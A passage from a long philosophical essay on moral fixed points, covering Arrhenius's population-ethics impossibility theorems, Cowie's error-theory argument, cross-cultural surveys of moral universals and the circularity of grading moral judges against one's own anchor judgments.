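Steps 1 to 3 imply that Lower Crowd is at least as good as Crowd, and step 4 implies that it is worse.

This reasoning assumes that "at least as good as" is transitive: if one population is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third. Some philosophers would rather give up transitivity than any of the conditions, but that probably doesn't help them much. Arrhenius has a version of the theorem about what people ought to choose, which does not assume transitivity and in which every available choice turns out to be forbidden. In *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity* he argues that even the theorems about better and worse do not need transitivity.

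### From a contradiction to error theory

Cowie's argument for error theory is short:

1. If the five conditions are not all true, no moral claims are true.
2. The five conditions contradict one another, so they are not all true.
3. So no moral claims are true.

If people who make moral judgments are trying to state truths, it follows that all of them are in error.

Premise 1 needs a defence, since one false claim does not normally make every other claim on the subject false. Cowie considers two defences and rejects both. The first is an analogy with mathematics. If a trustworthy mathematician convinced someone that 1 + 1 = 2 was false, that person might reasonably wonder whether they knew any mathematics at all. This would threaten their knowledge of mathematics, but error theory is about whether claims are true. The second defence is that the five conditions are the basic principles that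 explain why all other moral claims are true. But they look too specific for that, and people who had built their morality on a contradiction could still try building it on something else.

Cowie's preferred defence uses Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's own theory. If the concept of goodness guarantees all five conditions, it guarantees a contradiction, so nothing could be good, just as nothing could be a round square. Cowie argues that the conditions have the four marks of conceptual truths at least as clearly as Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's examples do. Someone who denied that the first island was better would baffle most listeners, and we might doubt that the speaker meant what we mean by "better". Cowie admits that Egalitarian Dominance is the clearest case but thinks the other four are also good candidates.

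One might expect the weaker, conditional fixed points to avoid the problem, since they do not imply that anything is good or wrong. Cowie replies that his argument works just as well with them. Let G be the claim that something is good or bad, and let C1 to C5 be the five conditions:

- If G, then C1; if G, then C2; and so on up to C5.
- C1 to C5 are not all true.
- So G is false.

If a tester used conditional anchors to be fair to error theorists, only error theorists could then honestly earn full marks. An error theorist could consistently accept all five conditionals because she denies G, but a judge who thinks that something is good or bad could not.

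### How certain are the conditions?

Cowie's argument works only if all five conditions are as certain as the claim that killing for fun is wrong. One objection is that most of them are too complicated to be that certain. Cowie answers that simple moral claims also look complicated when a philosopher spells them out. For example, "It is wrong to kill many innocent people to satisfy a mild desire" becomes a statement about any person, any group, any act of killing that group, and some strength of desire. But nobody needs the long version to see that the killing is wrong, whereas whether Arrhenius's conditions contradict each other depends on their details.

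In *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, Thomas found a mistake in the proof of the sixth theorem. As Arrhenius words Weak Quality Addition, the number of awful lives can depend on who else exists, but the proof needs a single number that works whoever else exists. Thomas also points out that some informal wordings of General Non-Extreme Priority allow a similar dependence, and that the proofs fail with those wordings. Cowie's wording is one of them, so the proofs don't show that the five claims contradict each other exactly as he states them. Slightly stronger versions do contradict each other, and they are nearly as plausible, so Cowie could adopt them. But someone who finds the conditions obvious is unlikely to know which version she finds obvious, a difficulty that doesn't arise for the claim that humiliating people for pleasure is wrong.

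The proof also assumes that a finite number of slight steps in welfare always leads from an excellent life to an awful one. In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)*, Thornley illustrates a doubt about this with a story by Roger Crisp. A soul may choose between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and that of an oyster, which feels mild pleasure for as long as the soul likes. Many people think that no number of extra days could make the oyster's life as good as Haydn's. Perhaps only something like love or autonomy could, and perhaps nobody can gain these in slight steps.

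If so, a theory can satisfy all five conditions by ranking populations by their total of higher goods, such as love, and using lesser goods, such as mild pleasure, only to break ties. Carlson (2015), in *On Some Impossibility Theorems in Population Ethics*, accepts that the five conditions are very plausible but concludes that Arrhenius has not shown that they rule out every acceptable theory. Thornley then restores the contradiction by adding risk. His conditions imply, roughly, that a large enough gain for others can make up for a slightly higher risk of a loss to one person. These conditions are also plausible, and they don't rely on the assumption about slight steps, so a contradiction of this kind may well be unavoidable. Still, specialists took years to find out which claims produce it.

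Careful people also reject some of the conditions for moral reasons. Total utilitarians, who rank populations by the sum of everyone's welfare, deny Weak Quality Addition because, on their view, enough lives barely worth living can add up to more than any number of excellent ones. Knutsson denies that making well-off people even better off can compensate for someone else's suffering, and considers such trade-offs immoral, so he would not accept General Non-Extreme Priority. A tester should treat these as contested cases, even if one side seems obvious to her.

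Cowie (2022), in *Why Moral Paradoxes Support Error Theory*, argues that paradoxes of many kinds force anyone who believes in moral truths to accept some very counterintuitive ones. One of his examples, from the philosopher Larry Temkin, is simpler and so avoids the complaint about complexity. It seems that for any pain, a slightly milder one would be worse if it lasted long enough. It also seems that no mosquito bite, however long it itched, could be worse than a day of torture. But if "worse than" is transitive, we can start with a day of torture and make the pain slightly milder and much longer at each step until we reach an itch that is worse than the torture.

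In *An Erroneous Argument for Error Theory*, Kahn replies to this second paper that someone who gives up a general principle only has to accept that it has at least one exception. For example, she could deny that a longer, slightly milder pain is always worse without saying that it never is. This is a good reply for the principle about pain and for Arrhenius's longer conditions, though even one exception to Egalitarian Dominance would be strange. Kahn also observes that most people have firm views about the Holocaust and none about principles of population ethics, so giving up the principles would change ordinary morality much less than giving up those views would. Error theorists also don't save any of the claims that realists have to give up, because they reject every moral claim.

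### Giving up one condition

A defender of fixed points could take one condition off the list, but Cowie replies that she must also say the condition is false. He finds Egalitarian Dominance so hard to deny that error theory may be no more counterintuitive than denying it. An error theorist can at least say that *if* anything were better than anything else, the first island would be better than the second.

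But nobody has to deny that condition. Total utilitarians keep it and three of the others. The defender doesn't have to decide which condition is false, either. A shopkeeper whose accounts don't balance knows they contain a mistake before she finds it, and she has no reason to conclude that she made no sales.

Cowie discusses two other responses. A pluralist could say there are several consistent sets of claims about goodness, each leaving out a different condition, and that none is truer than the rest. He finds this unattractive because every set rejects something that seems undeniable. He thinks pluralism would be better if different moral theories shared a common core and disagreed about the rest. The second is to replace goodness with a new concept, goodness*, which by stipulation does not satisfy all five conditions. Cowie says this would still be an error theory about goodness, but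 admits he finds it hard to explain what is wrong with it.

The history of mathematics suggests that replacing or repairing a concept need not be so bad. Around 1900 it seemed evident that for every description there is a set of exactly the things that fit it. Bertrand Russell then asked about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, which is a member of itself if and only if it isn't. Mathematicians gave up the claim about descriptions but kept the claim that sets with the same members are the same set, which Cuneo and Shafer-Landau offer as an example of a conceptual truth. Whether we call this a new concept or a better understanding of the old one, few people think that everything said about sets before Russell was false.

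So the contradiction alone does not establish error theory. Cowie also needs the premise that the concept of goodness guarantees all five conditions, and that premise is much less credible than the claim that killing for fun is wrong. He calls his argument "doubly conditional" and says he isn't sure there are any substantive conceptual truths. He also concedes that it is hard to tell whether a claim has the four marks without first deciding whether it is a conceptual truth. For instance, a politician's excuses may baffle us without containing any conceptual mistake.

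Cuneo and Shafer-Landau can say that one of the five conditions only appears to have the marks, or that it has them but is not a conceptual truth, which they have always allowed is possible. Either way, a tester should trust the marks less.

### Safety in pro tanto claims

Most of Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's examples are better protected against contradiction because they are only pro tanto. For example, the father's wishes and his safety can both count, even if his daughter cannot fully respect his wishes and also keep him safe.

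Arrhenius's conditions include the phrase "other things being equal", which excludes differences besides welfare, such as one population having more freedom than the other. With those differences excluded, each condition ranks whole populations, so the conditions are not pro tanto. If we weakened them so that each gave only one consideration in favour of a ranking, the circle of comparisons would no longer be a contradiction, because Crowd could be better than Lower Crowd in one way and worse in another.

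Pro tanto claims avoid the risk of conflict, but they don't test how a judge weighs one consideration against another. If the tester strengthens her anchors to test this weighing, she brings back that risk.

### Choosing anchors that can all be true

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau grant that their list may contain mistakes. They also admit that their evidence cannot rule out that the fixed points are "illusory", by which they mean that the propositions seem evidently true but are false. But they don't think that there could be a world like ours in which killing for fun is not even pro tanto wrong, or that anything they reasonably believe allows for such a world.

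A contradiction among claims puts a definite limit on how confident a tester can reasonably be in every one of them. If at least one of five claims is false, their probabilities of being false must add up to at least 1, an average of at least 20%. She therefore cannot reasonably be more than 80% sure of every one of them. If she were 99% sure of each, the probabilities would add up to only 0.05. With a hundred jointly inconsistent claims, the limit rises to 99%, so a long list can contain a contradiction even though each claim on it deserves great confidence.

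Comparing anchors in pairs will not reveal a contradiction that arises only among three or more claims. A better method is to look for a single moral outlook on which all the anchors are true. W. D. Ross thought that people have several basic duties, such as keeping promises, showing gratitude and not harming others, and that any of them can outweigh another. Someone with an outlook like his could accept all ten of Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's examples, which is good evidence that the ten are consistent. It isn't evidence that they are true, since a slaveholder in the 1830s could also have drawn up a consistent list.

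If the tester finds no such outlook, she should stop scoring the conflicting claims. Otherwise she will mark down a judge who notices the conflict and gives up one of the claims, and reward a judge who agrees with everything. She can still present the claims together and ask the judge which he would give up, and why.

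## How many moral fixed points are there?

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau give ten examples of moral fixed points and say that their list is incomplete. A complete list would be endless if we counted every separate sentence, but if we counted only the principles behind the sentences, there may be fewer than ten, and perhaps just one. A tester is more interested in how many of the claims a judge could get wrong while getting the others right. Nobody knows that number, but it is much smaller than the number of sentences.

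### Sentences, principles and separate mistakes

It is wrong to torture someone for fun. It is also wrong to torture someone for humming, for arriving late, or to settle a bet. Anyone can extend this list by thinking of more trivial motives, and each new sentence will be about as certain as the one before. The list grows even faster if the act varies too. Twenty cruel acts and fifty trivial motives make 1,000 sentences, but a judge could get them all right by knowing that trivial motives don't justify cruelty.

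Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's own list has some of this repetition. Four of the ten examples are about killing, torturing or humiliating people for pleasure, out of annoyance or to satisfy a mild desire. All four fall under the principle that it is wrong to do people serious harm for a trivial reason. A fifth example, about imposing severe burdens on people because of how they look, could fall under the same principle or under a separate one about discrimination. So the ten examples contain six or seven principles.

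There may be fewer still. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau suggest that some of their examples might follow from broader fixed points, such as that it is wrong to harm other rational agents merely for pleasure. A utilitarian would try to derive all ten examples from the single principle that people should promote everyone's happiness.

But counting principles doesn't tell a tester how many separate mistakes a judge could make. Even if gratitude and promise-keeping have the same ultimate justification, a child may learn to thank people years before she learns to keep her word. A man who is indifferent to other people's suffering will probably misjudge killing, humiliation and easy rescues, whether or not one principle connects them. The tester can only find out which mistakes occur together by observing judges who make them, and few judges make any mistakes about fixed points. Until she knows more,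 she should assume that near-duplicate fixed points add little evidence.

### Three published lists

Other philosophers have listed basic moral claims for their own purposes. W. D. Ross listed seven basic duties, which he called "prima facie duties": keeping promises, making amends for wrongs, showing gratitude, being just, helping others, improving oneself and not harming others.

The philosopher Bernard Gert listed ten moral rules in *Common Morality* (2004). Five forbid killing, causing pain, disabling, depriving people of freedom and depriving them of pleasure. The other five forbid deceiving and cheating, and require people to keep their promises, obey the law and do their duty, which for Gert mainly means the duties of a job or role. He held that people may break a rule if an impartial, rational person could accept everyone knowing that they too may break it in such circumstances.

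| | Cuneo and Shafer-Landau | Ross | Gert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 examples | 7 duties | 10 rules |
| Typical entry | A narrow kind of act, with its motive or cost | A general reason for or against acting | A general rule with justified exceptions |
| Harming people | 4 or 5 entries | 1 entry | 5 entries |
| Promises | 1 entry | 1 entry, which also covers lying | 1 entry, plus another for deceiving |
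| Gratitude | 1 entry | 1 entry | None |
| Helping people | 1 entry | 1 entry | None |

Some of these differences come only from how the duties are grouped. Ross thought a person who makes a statement implicitly promises to tell the truth, so he counted lying as a kind of broken promise, while Gert gave deception its own rule. Gert could have combined his five rules about harm into one, leaving six rules in total. Ross thought justice, helping others and self-improvement might all belong to a general duty to produce as much good as possible, which would reduce his seven duties to five.

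Other differences are disagreements about morality. Gert's list has no rule requiring people to help others, because he thought morality encourages such help as an ideal but does not generally require it. Ross's list has no separate duty to obey the law. A tester who wants anchors that careful people accept should therefore be wary of copying any of these lists whole. All three include claims about harm and promises, but Ross and Gert state theirs much more broadly than Cuneo and Shafer-Landau do.

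### How much of the list must a morality include?

According to Cuneo and Shafer-Landau, a moral system must include "a sufficiently wide range" of the fixed points. Swinburne requires "almost all" of them. He doesn't require all of them because he expects that, whatever the list, someone would dispute it, and because people are surer of some fixed points than of others.

Whether a person accepts almost all the fixed points depends on how the tester counts them. Suppose a man accepts nine of the ten examples, or 90%, but sees nothing wrong with breaking promises for convenience. If the tester adds ninety sentences about torture, the man will accept 99%, although he hasn't changed his mind. Suppose another man sees nothing wrong with harming people for trivial reasons, and so rejects the four examples about killing, torture and humiliation. He accepts only 60% of the examples, but if the tester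 counts seven principles instead, he accepts six of them, or 86%, which makes his views look better than they are.

"A sufficiently wide range" is vaguer than "almost all", but it has the advantage that adding more sentences about torture doesn't widen the range. Neither phrase specifies how much more serious it is to deny that torture is wrong than to reject a claim about gratitude.

Both thresholds also have the odd consequence that no single claim has to belong to every morality. If a morality must include at least nine of the ten examples, ten communities could each leave out a different one, and then no example would belong to all ten moralities. This seems to fit Swinburne's picture, in which the moral systems of different groups overlap without having exactly the same fixed points. He thinks a person could move in small, reasoned steps from a narrow tribal morality to a much wider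 one while keeping most of the fixed points. On this view, one wrong answer does not show that a judge has no morality, though a wrong answer about torture could still be a good reason to stop consulting it.

### The price of certainty

The qualifications that make the fixed points so plausible also exclude cases that a judge might get wrong. The table below starts with Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's claim about promises and removes its qualifications one at a time.

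| Claim | A case it covers | How far people agree |
|---|---|---|
| It is pro tanto wrong to break a promise on which someone is relying, merely for convenience. | A man leaves his neighbour waiting outside the hospital because he wants to watch football. | Almost everyone agrees, apart from error theorists. |
| It is pro tanto wrong to break a promise merely for convenience. | A son promised his dying mother that he would visit her grave every week, and stops because it is a nuisance. | Some people think the promise still counts. Others think he wrongs nobody, because nobody is relying on him. |
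| It is pro tanto wrong to break a promise. | A hired killer takes the job, then changes his mind. | Some people think every promise has a little weight. Others think a promise to do evil has none. |
| It is wrong to break a promise. | A driver takes a bleeding stranger to hospital instead of taking his colleague to the airport. | Almost everyone rejects the claim. |

Agreement starts to weaken when the claim covers promises that nobody relies on, and hardly anyone accepts it once "pro tanto" is removed. Each claim in the table implies the one above it, so it can't be more probable than that one. The broader claim could in principle be just as certain, but it has more ways to be false.

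The same thing can happen when someone replaces many narrow claims with one principle. Swinburne imagines two people who believe that killing is wrong except in cases such as self-defence, war, revenge for a murdered relative and court-ordered execution. They could replace this list with the principle that it is wrong to kill anyone except to prevent another killing. The principle is simpler and explains many of their verdicts, but it also forbids capital punishment. Swinburne thinks that someone who is very sure that capital punishment is justified would be rational to reject the principle. A tester who uses broad principles to avoid repetition may therefore turn anchors that were certain into contested ones.

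To see what the qualifications do, let *w* be the weight of the moral considerations against an act and *v* the weight of whatever counts in its favour. The act is wrong overall if *w* > *v*.

- "Pro tanto wrong" means only that something counts against the act, so *w* > 0.
- "Merely" and "simply" remove the competing considerations, so *v* is close to 0.
- "Costless" does the same in the claim that one should act justly when doing so costs nothing. If acting justly has no cost, the cost cannot count in favour of acting unjustly.

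With these qualifications, a judge can give the right answer as long as it gives *w* any positive value. A judge that rates breaking a promise as slightly worse than forgetting to say "good morning" will get the same score as one that rates it as nearly as bad as theft.

Swinburne's version of the claim about promises is more demanding. He leaves out "pro tanto" and says it is obligatory not to break such a promise for convenience, and he counts an act as obligatory only if doing it is very important overall. A judge who gives promises a tiny weight would fail this version, but this version is also easier to dispute. If a man skips a promised coffee with a friend because it is raining, many people would say he has behaved a little badly without thinking it was very important for him to go.

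"Merely" also hides disagreements about when a fixed point applies. Suppose the woman with the ailing father once promised him that she would never move him into a home, and after three years of nursing him she is exhausted. One adviser might call her exhaustion an inconvenience, and another a serious reason to break the promise. Both accept that it is pro tanto wrong to break a promise merely for convenience, but they disagree about whether she would be doing that. "Costless" raises a different problem, because acting justly nearly always requires some sacrifice. Even returning a dropped wallet takes a few minutes, and the claim about costless justice doesn't imply anything about how much trouble a person should take.

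People who reach opposite verdicts can also agree on pro tanto claims. Swinburne's example is a dispute over helping a depressed person to die. An opponent may emphasise the value of life and the chance of recovery, while a supporter may emphasise that the person firmly wishes to die and that no one else would be harmed. Each may admit that the other's considerations have some weight and disagree only about which weigh more.

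### What anthropologists have found

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau say that nearly everyone, in every period and culture, has accepted the fixed points. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) provides some relevant evidence from a test of the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of conduct: helping family, helping one's group, reciprocating, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting property.

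Curry and his co-authors took a standard sample of 60 societies in six regions of the world from an archive of ethnographies, which are books and articles that describe how particular peoples live. For each society, the archive had at least 1,200 pages of material, and at least one professional ethnographer had lived there for more than a year and knew the language. The researchers collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms, and recorded whether each presented any of the seven kinds of conduct as morally good or bad. Of the 962 moral assessments they found, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where an ethnographer reported that people admired open theft as a sign of dominance. Seven other paragraphs about Chuuk approved of respecting property.

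This result is impressive, but 99.9% is a share of the assessments that the researchers found, not of people or societies. On average, they found approval of only 4.4 of the seven kinds of conduct in each society. They found approval of fairness in just 15% of societies, partly because they counted only the division of disputed goods and not sharing in general. Gaps in the record probably explain much of the remaining shortfall, since the researchers tended to find more of the seven in societies with more material in the archive. Their coding rules also made favourable results more likely, because they counted a mere mention of "property rights" as approval.

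In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the work to 256 societies, including the original 60. They had a computer count words associated with each kind of conduct, such as "clan" for family and "gallant" for bravery, in 9,653 paragraphs about ethics. They used the earlier hand-coded results to estimate which paragraphs expressed each value.

| Kind of conduct | Found by hand, 60 societies | Estimated from words, same 60 | Estimated from words, all 256 |
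|---|---|---|---|
| Helping family | 78% | 88% | 80% |
| Helping one's group | 73% | 95% | 90% |
| Reciprocating | 72% | 88% | 74% |
| Being brave (or generous, in the word counts) | 53% | 92% | 81% |
| Deferring to superiors | 58% | 92% | 84% |
| Dividing goods fairly | 15% | 58% | 47% |
| Respecting property | 90% | 85% | 78% |

The larger survey is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Its method agreed with the hand coding about 80% of the time but produced many false positives. Of the 579 paragraphs it flagged as expressing family values, for example, the human coders had found those values in only 110. It also can't distinguish praise from blame, so it would treat a paragraph condemning loyalty to one's family the same as one praising it. Alfano and colleagues argue that the seven values are probably about as common in the 196 added societies as in the original 60, because the relevant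 words appear about as often in both groups. That is plausible, but word frequency is indirect evidence of what people approve of.

Neither survey tested Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's ten examples. One of the seven categories, reciprocity, includes fulfilling contracts and showing gratitude, so it comes close to two of the examples, but none of the categories is about cruelty. In a comment published with the 2019 study, the psychologist Paul Bloom suspects that any community would blame a visitor who punched someone in the face, and that such harm may be more central to morality than bravery or property is. Curry and colleagues reply that people judge harm by its context, condemning assault but approving of punishment and self-defence. The fixed points about cruelty avoid this dispute because their wording excludes punishment and self-defence.

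Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015) provide more direct evidence about harm in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*. They interviewed 237 adults in five small-scale societies in South America, Indonesia and the Pacific, and in Ukraine and California. Participants heard seven short stories about clear wrongs, including a rape, a theft from a stranger and a man's unprovoked beating of his wife, and rated each act from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". On average across the stories, about 95% of participants rated the act bad or extremely bad.

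The researchers then asked the participants to judge the same acts again under different conditions. In all seven societies, people judged the acts less severely if they had happened long ago or far away. In four of them, people were also more lenient if a local authority had said the act was "not bad". Because everyone judged the original story first, some participants may have taken the repeated question as a hint to change their answer. Those who became more lenient also did not necessarily approve of the act. Still, the results suggest that two people can agree an act is wrong but differ in how seriously they take it when the victim is a stranger in a distant country.

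Even perfect agreement would not show that a moral claim is true. Curry and colleagues found no society that condemned deferring to superiors, but few philosophers would conclude that such deference is a moral fixed point. Curry and colleagues explain the agreement by saying that these values help people cooperate, which they could do whether or not any moral claim is true. An error theorist could therefore accept all their findings. The findings are stronger evidence against the view that the fixed points are merely the customs of modern Western societies.

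General approval of a kind of conduct also shows very little about whom it protects. For respect for property, Curry and colleagues told their coders to look for disapproval of stealing "from your group at least". They noted that societies varied in who could own what, and that in some, people could own other people. A society that punished anyone who helped a slave to escape could presumably have counted as respecting property. Alfano and colleagues found several reports of people who admired theft from outsiders. One ethnographer wrote that the Bedouin considered stealing an enemy's cattle an exploit to be proud of, and on the island of Wogeo, near New Guinea, families treated their boys' raids on another village's gardens as a good joke.

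Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's wording leaves similar gaps. Their claim about recreational killing covers any "fellow person", but people who agree with it may disagree about who that includes. A tester can make the claim more specific by naming the victim, such as by asking whether it is wrong to kill a captured enemy for sport. This version would probably get less agreement across history than the original, since Roman crowds watched prisoners of war die in the arena for entertainment. But the answer would show whether a judge applies the claim to people whom others have left out.

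## Is it circular to pick the test cases by our own moral judgment?

A tester who asks advisers whether it is wrong to kill a captured enemy for sport has to use her own moral judgment to decide which answer is correct. But she wanted an adviser because she did not fully trust that judgment, so it may seem odd to use it to grade the advisers.

### The missing independent check

Sarah McGrath, a philosopher at Princeton, says in *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, that it is harder to check who is reliable in ethics than in weather forecasting or shoemaking. If a phone app predicts rain within half an hour, its user can go outside and see. Two cobblers may have rival theories of shoemaking, but their customers can tell whose shoes are comfortable and last. Peter Singer, a utilitarian, and Christine Korsgaard, a follower of Kant, also have different theories,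 which lead them to different answers. But to decide which of them is more reliable, "we have to use our own moral judgment", which is not an independent check.

Pierson points out that people with poor moral judgment will therefore tend to choose advisers who share their mistakes. By contrast, someone with no sense of direction can still tell which friends are good navigators by whether they get him home.

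The missing check may explain why it seems strange to take moral beliefs from other people. A driver who turns left because his wife has the better sense of direction is sensible. But suppose he knows as much about farming as she does and sees no reason himself to think eating meat is wrong, yet believes it is because she told him so. Most people find this peculiar. One explanation is that there are no moral truths for her to know better than he does, and McGrath's *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) develops the challenge this poses for realists. Realists can accept another explanation, that she may well know better but he has no good way to find out whether she does.

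McGrath thinks people get some feedback on their moral judgments. Unrest in a society is some evidence that the society is unjust. And if someone has usually come to agree with a friend after thinking more about their disagreements, he has a reason to take the friend seriously the next time they disagree. Both kinds of evidence can mislead, since a ruthless police force can prevent unrest and a friend may win arguments by being persistent. The person who changed his mind is also using his new opinions to judge that they are better than his old ones.

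A moral theory's historical record has the same limitation. Pierson suggests that utilitarians were ahead of their time on slavery, women's rights and the treatment of animals. McGrath agrees that this counts in favour of their view, though one would have to compare the records of rival schools. But we judge these records by what people believe now, and a slaveholder in the 1830s would have counted the utilitarians' opposition to slavery against them.

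### The credentials problem

Michael Cholbi presents the missing check as a dilemma, which he calls the credentials problem. Only moral experts could check another expert's credentials, and they don't need her advice. Everyone else needs it but knows too little to tell whether the advice they get about a complex situation is correct. Cholbi also thinks a real expert must be motivated by her own moral judgments, but this doesn't help anyone find her, because someone who gives bad advice can live by it too.

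In a later chapter, *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* (2018), Cholbi argues that part of moral expertise is knowing the correct or best moral theory. If so, checking credentials directly looks even harder, because the tester would need to know which theory that is.

The dilemma depends on the words "complex situation". Riaz (2021) remarks that McGrath and most other philosophers seem to pose it only for hard cases, and that nobody has argued for this restriction. A patient who can't read an X-ray can still tell that a surgeon is about to operate on the wrong leg. Similarly, the woman with the ailing father knows that the staff must not mock him for fun, even if she doesn't know whether to move him into the home. She doesn't need to be an expert to dismiss an adviser who gets this easy question wrong. But the question does little to help her choose between Singer and Korsgaard, who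 would both get it right.

She might instead judge an adviser by his preparation rather than his answers. Lohmar (2021), in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, observes that people already do this with themselves. Someone deciding how much to give to charity may gather facts, look for signs of self-interest and talk to people she respects, because she expects her future self to answer more accurately than she would now. Lohmar concludes that she would become more reliable still if she also had a philosopher's training, reading and critics. Since moral philosophers already have these advantages, he infers that they are more reliable than the average person.

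McGrath's criticism of Singer's similar list of qualifications also applies here. Undergraduates who paid attention in an introductory course would nearly satisfy Singer's list, and professors who satisfy it completely still contradict one another. Preparation also helps most when a person starts from roughly sound convictions. A slaveholder who spent a year reading defences of slavery might only get better at defending it. Lohmar's view that ordinary people do at least somewhat better than chance on moral questions is plausible, but nobody could confirm it without knowing some of the answers. Looking at preparation may therefore reduce a tester's need for anchors, but does not remove it.

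### Trusting ourselves, and watching what happens

Paulina Sliwa (2012) argues in *In defense of moral testimony* that taking moral beliefs from others is no more problematic than taking other beliefs from them. She considers it too strong to demand an independent check on an adviser's moral judgment, because people have no such check on their own. Anyone who refuses to trust an adviser for lack of a check should stop trusting herself as well.

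The same problem arises outside ethics. If people must know that a source is reliable before it can give them knowledge, they seem unable to start gaining knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* notes that this requirement leads to the ancient problem of the criterion: we need some truths to check which sources are reliable, but we need a reliable source to find out which claims are true.

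Sliwa's reply works against someone who distrusts advisers but trusts himself. A thorough sceptic would accept the parallel and distrust his own judgment too. The reply also doesn't help a tester choose between two advisers who disagree, since she can't independently check one any better than the other.

Riaz proposes a kind of evidence that she calls Feedback. Suppose an elder in a small village advises a man to end a feud with his brother over a field. A year later both households are calmer, and nothing else important has changed in their lives. Given what everyone knows about families, the change suggests that the advice was correct. Riaz thinks that if this happens in a high proportion of cases where people follow the elder's advice, the best explanation is that the elder has moral knowledge.

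One might object that people can prosper from bad advice. If the elder had told the man to forge the deed to the field, he might be richer and just as calm. Riaz recognises that the right act is often not the one that benefits the person who does it. So the neighbours must judge that a reconciliation is a good result and a successful fraud is not. Riaz admits that this takes some moral reasoning, but considers it so elementary that the expert is still needed.

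That seems right, but it means Feedback does not replace anchors. It applies easy moral knowledge to the results of advice, while a fixed-point test applies it to the judge's answers. Feedback can show whether advice on a difficult question turned out well, but it requires a lot of information about other people's lives, which is why Riaz's examples come from a close-knit, traditional community. The woman can decide only once whether to move her father this year, and if he declines afterwards, she may never learn whether the move caused it.

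### A gauge checked against its own readings

Philosophers have an example of what a worthless check looks like. Jonathan Vogel introduced it in 2000, and Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, retells it. Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, but she has no reason to think it is reliable and no other way to find out how much fuel she has. She reasons as follows:

1. On the first day the gauge reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full.
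2. She notes that the reading and the level in the tank match.
3. She does the same on each of the next nine days, and finds a match every time.
4. She concludes that the gauge has a perfect record and is therefore reliable.

Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Titelbaum explains that it looks like a serious problem for reliabilism, roughly the view that beliefs are justified if they come from a reliable process. Roxanne's gauge is in fact reliable, so on this view each of her beliefs about the tank is justified. Her conclusion that the gauge is reliable then seems justified too, even though she has learned nothing about the gauge.

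Stewart Cohen describes a shorter route to what he calls easy knowledge. A shopper sees a table that looks red and concludes that it is red. From this she infers that it is not a white table made to look red by red lights, although she has not checked the lighting.

Philosophers disagree about where Roxanne goes wrong. Some think she may trust the gauge on the first day but may not use its readings as evidence that it is reliable. Barnett argues that this position is hard to maintain. If she is justified in believing that the tank is full, and can see that the gauge reads "full", she can hardly be justified in remaining undecided about whether the reading is correct. After ten days of this, she can hardly be justified in remaining undecided about whether the gauge is reliable. He concludes that her mistake is to trust the gauge in the first place, when she has no reason to think it reliable.

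If Barnett is right, a tester needs a reason to trust her judgment about the anchors before she starts. She can have one without trusting her judgment about everything. Someone who couldn't judge a wine competition may still know when milk has gone sour. But if her only reason for trusting her verdict on recreational killing is that she finds it convincing, a critic will say that she is in Roxanne's position.

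### When a moral test resembles Roxanne's

Roxanne's test could not have shown that the gauge was wrong. If the needle had been stuck on "full" for ten days, she would still have recorded ten correct readings. But when a tester writes down her anchors in advance and then questions a stranger, the stranger may disagree with them. Her test is therefore not bootstrapping, even though she uses her own judgment to mark the answers. It does rely on her judgment being accurate, and it cannot check whether it is.

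She would be bootstrapping if she graded her own answers against her own convictions and concluded that she had good moral judgment. She would come close to bootstrapping if she dropped an anchor each time a favourite adviser rejected it, because that adviser could then never fail the test.

A subtler case is a judge that got its opinions from the person testing it. Suppose a car has a second fuel display wired to the same sensor as the first. The two will always agree, even if the sensor is broken. A son who learned his morals from his mother may be like the second display when she tests him, and so may a chatbot whose developers trained it to give answers that people similar to her approve of. If her anchors are true, the judge is right about them, wherever it got its answers. But on the contested case she wanted advice about, it may only repeat her own opinion, or the opinion of people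 much like her.

Agreement is better evidence when it comes from an independent judge. Suppose a stranger answers yes-or-no questions of a certain kind correctly 90% of the time, whether or not the tester gets them right. The stranger will agree with the tester 90% of the time when she is right and only 10% of the time when she is wrong, so the stranger's agreement is good evidence that she is right. A perfect copy of the tester would agree with her 100% of the time in both cases, so its agreement is no evidence that she is right.

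Most judges fall between the stranger and the copy. A priest from another country did not learn his morals from the tester, but the two may have read the same scriptures. Even people with no shared culture have shared ancestors, who may have passed on the same moral reactions to them. In that case, their agreement would be weaker evidence than it looks.

### The promise of conceptual truths

Conceptual truths seem to offer a way to avoid the circularity. If Cuneo and Shafer-Landau are right, the tester can know that killing for recreation is wrong by understanding what recreational killing and wrongness are. She would then rely on the same general ability that lets her see that whatever is actual is possible, which a critic who doubts her moral judgment will not usually doubt. So she could choose test cases without relying on the moral judgment in dispute.

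Cuneo and Shafer-Landau suggest using the fixed points in roughly this way. People's upbringing, class or place in history may have distorted some of their moral beliefs, and they can use the fixed points to decide which of their other moral beliefs to keep. Shafer-Landau, in *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge*, observes that we can identify typical sources of error, such as being drunk or consulting an astrologer, only because we already know many relevant truths. Likewise, we can show that disgust or self-interest makes moral judgments less accurate only if we already know some moral truths.

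Our sense that a claim follows from our concepts could still come from the source the tester is trying to avoid. Evolutionary arguments make this worry precise.

### The Remarkable Coincidence Argument

Like Olson, evolutionary debunkers hold that natural selection favoured useful moral beliefs, whether or not they were true. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau set out their case against nonnaturalism as the Remarkable Coincidence Argument:

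1. Moral concepts place no limits on the content of a moral system, so as far as the concepts go, any of a huge number of incompatible systems could be true.
2. Evolution has led people to accept only a small number of these systems.
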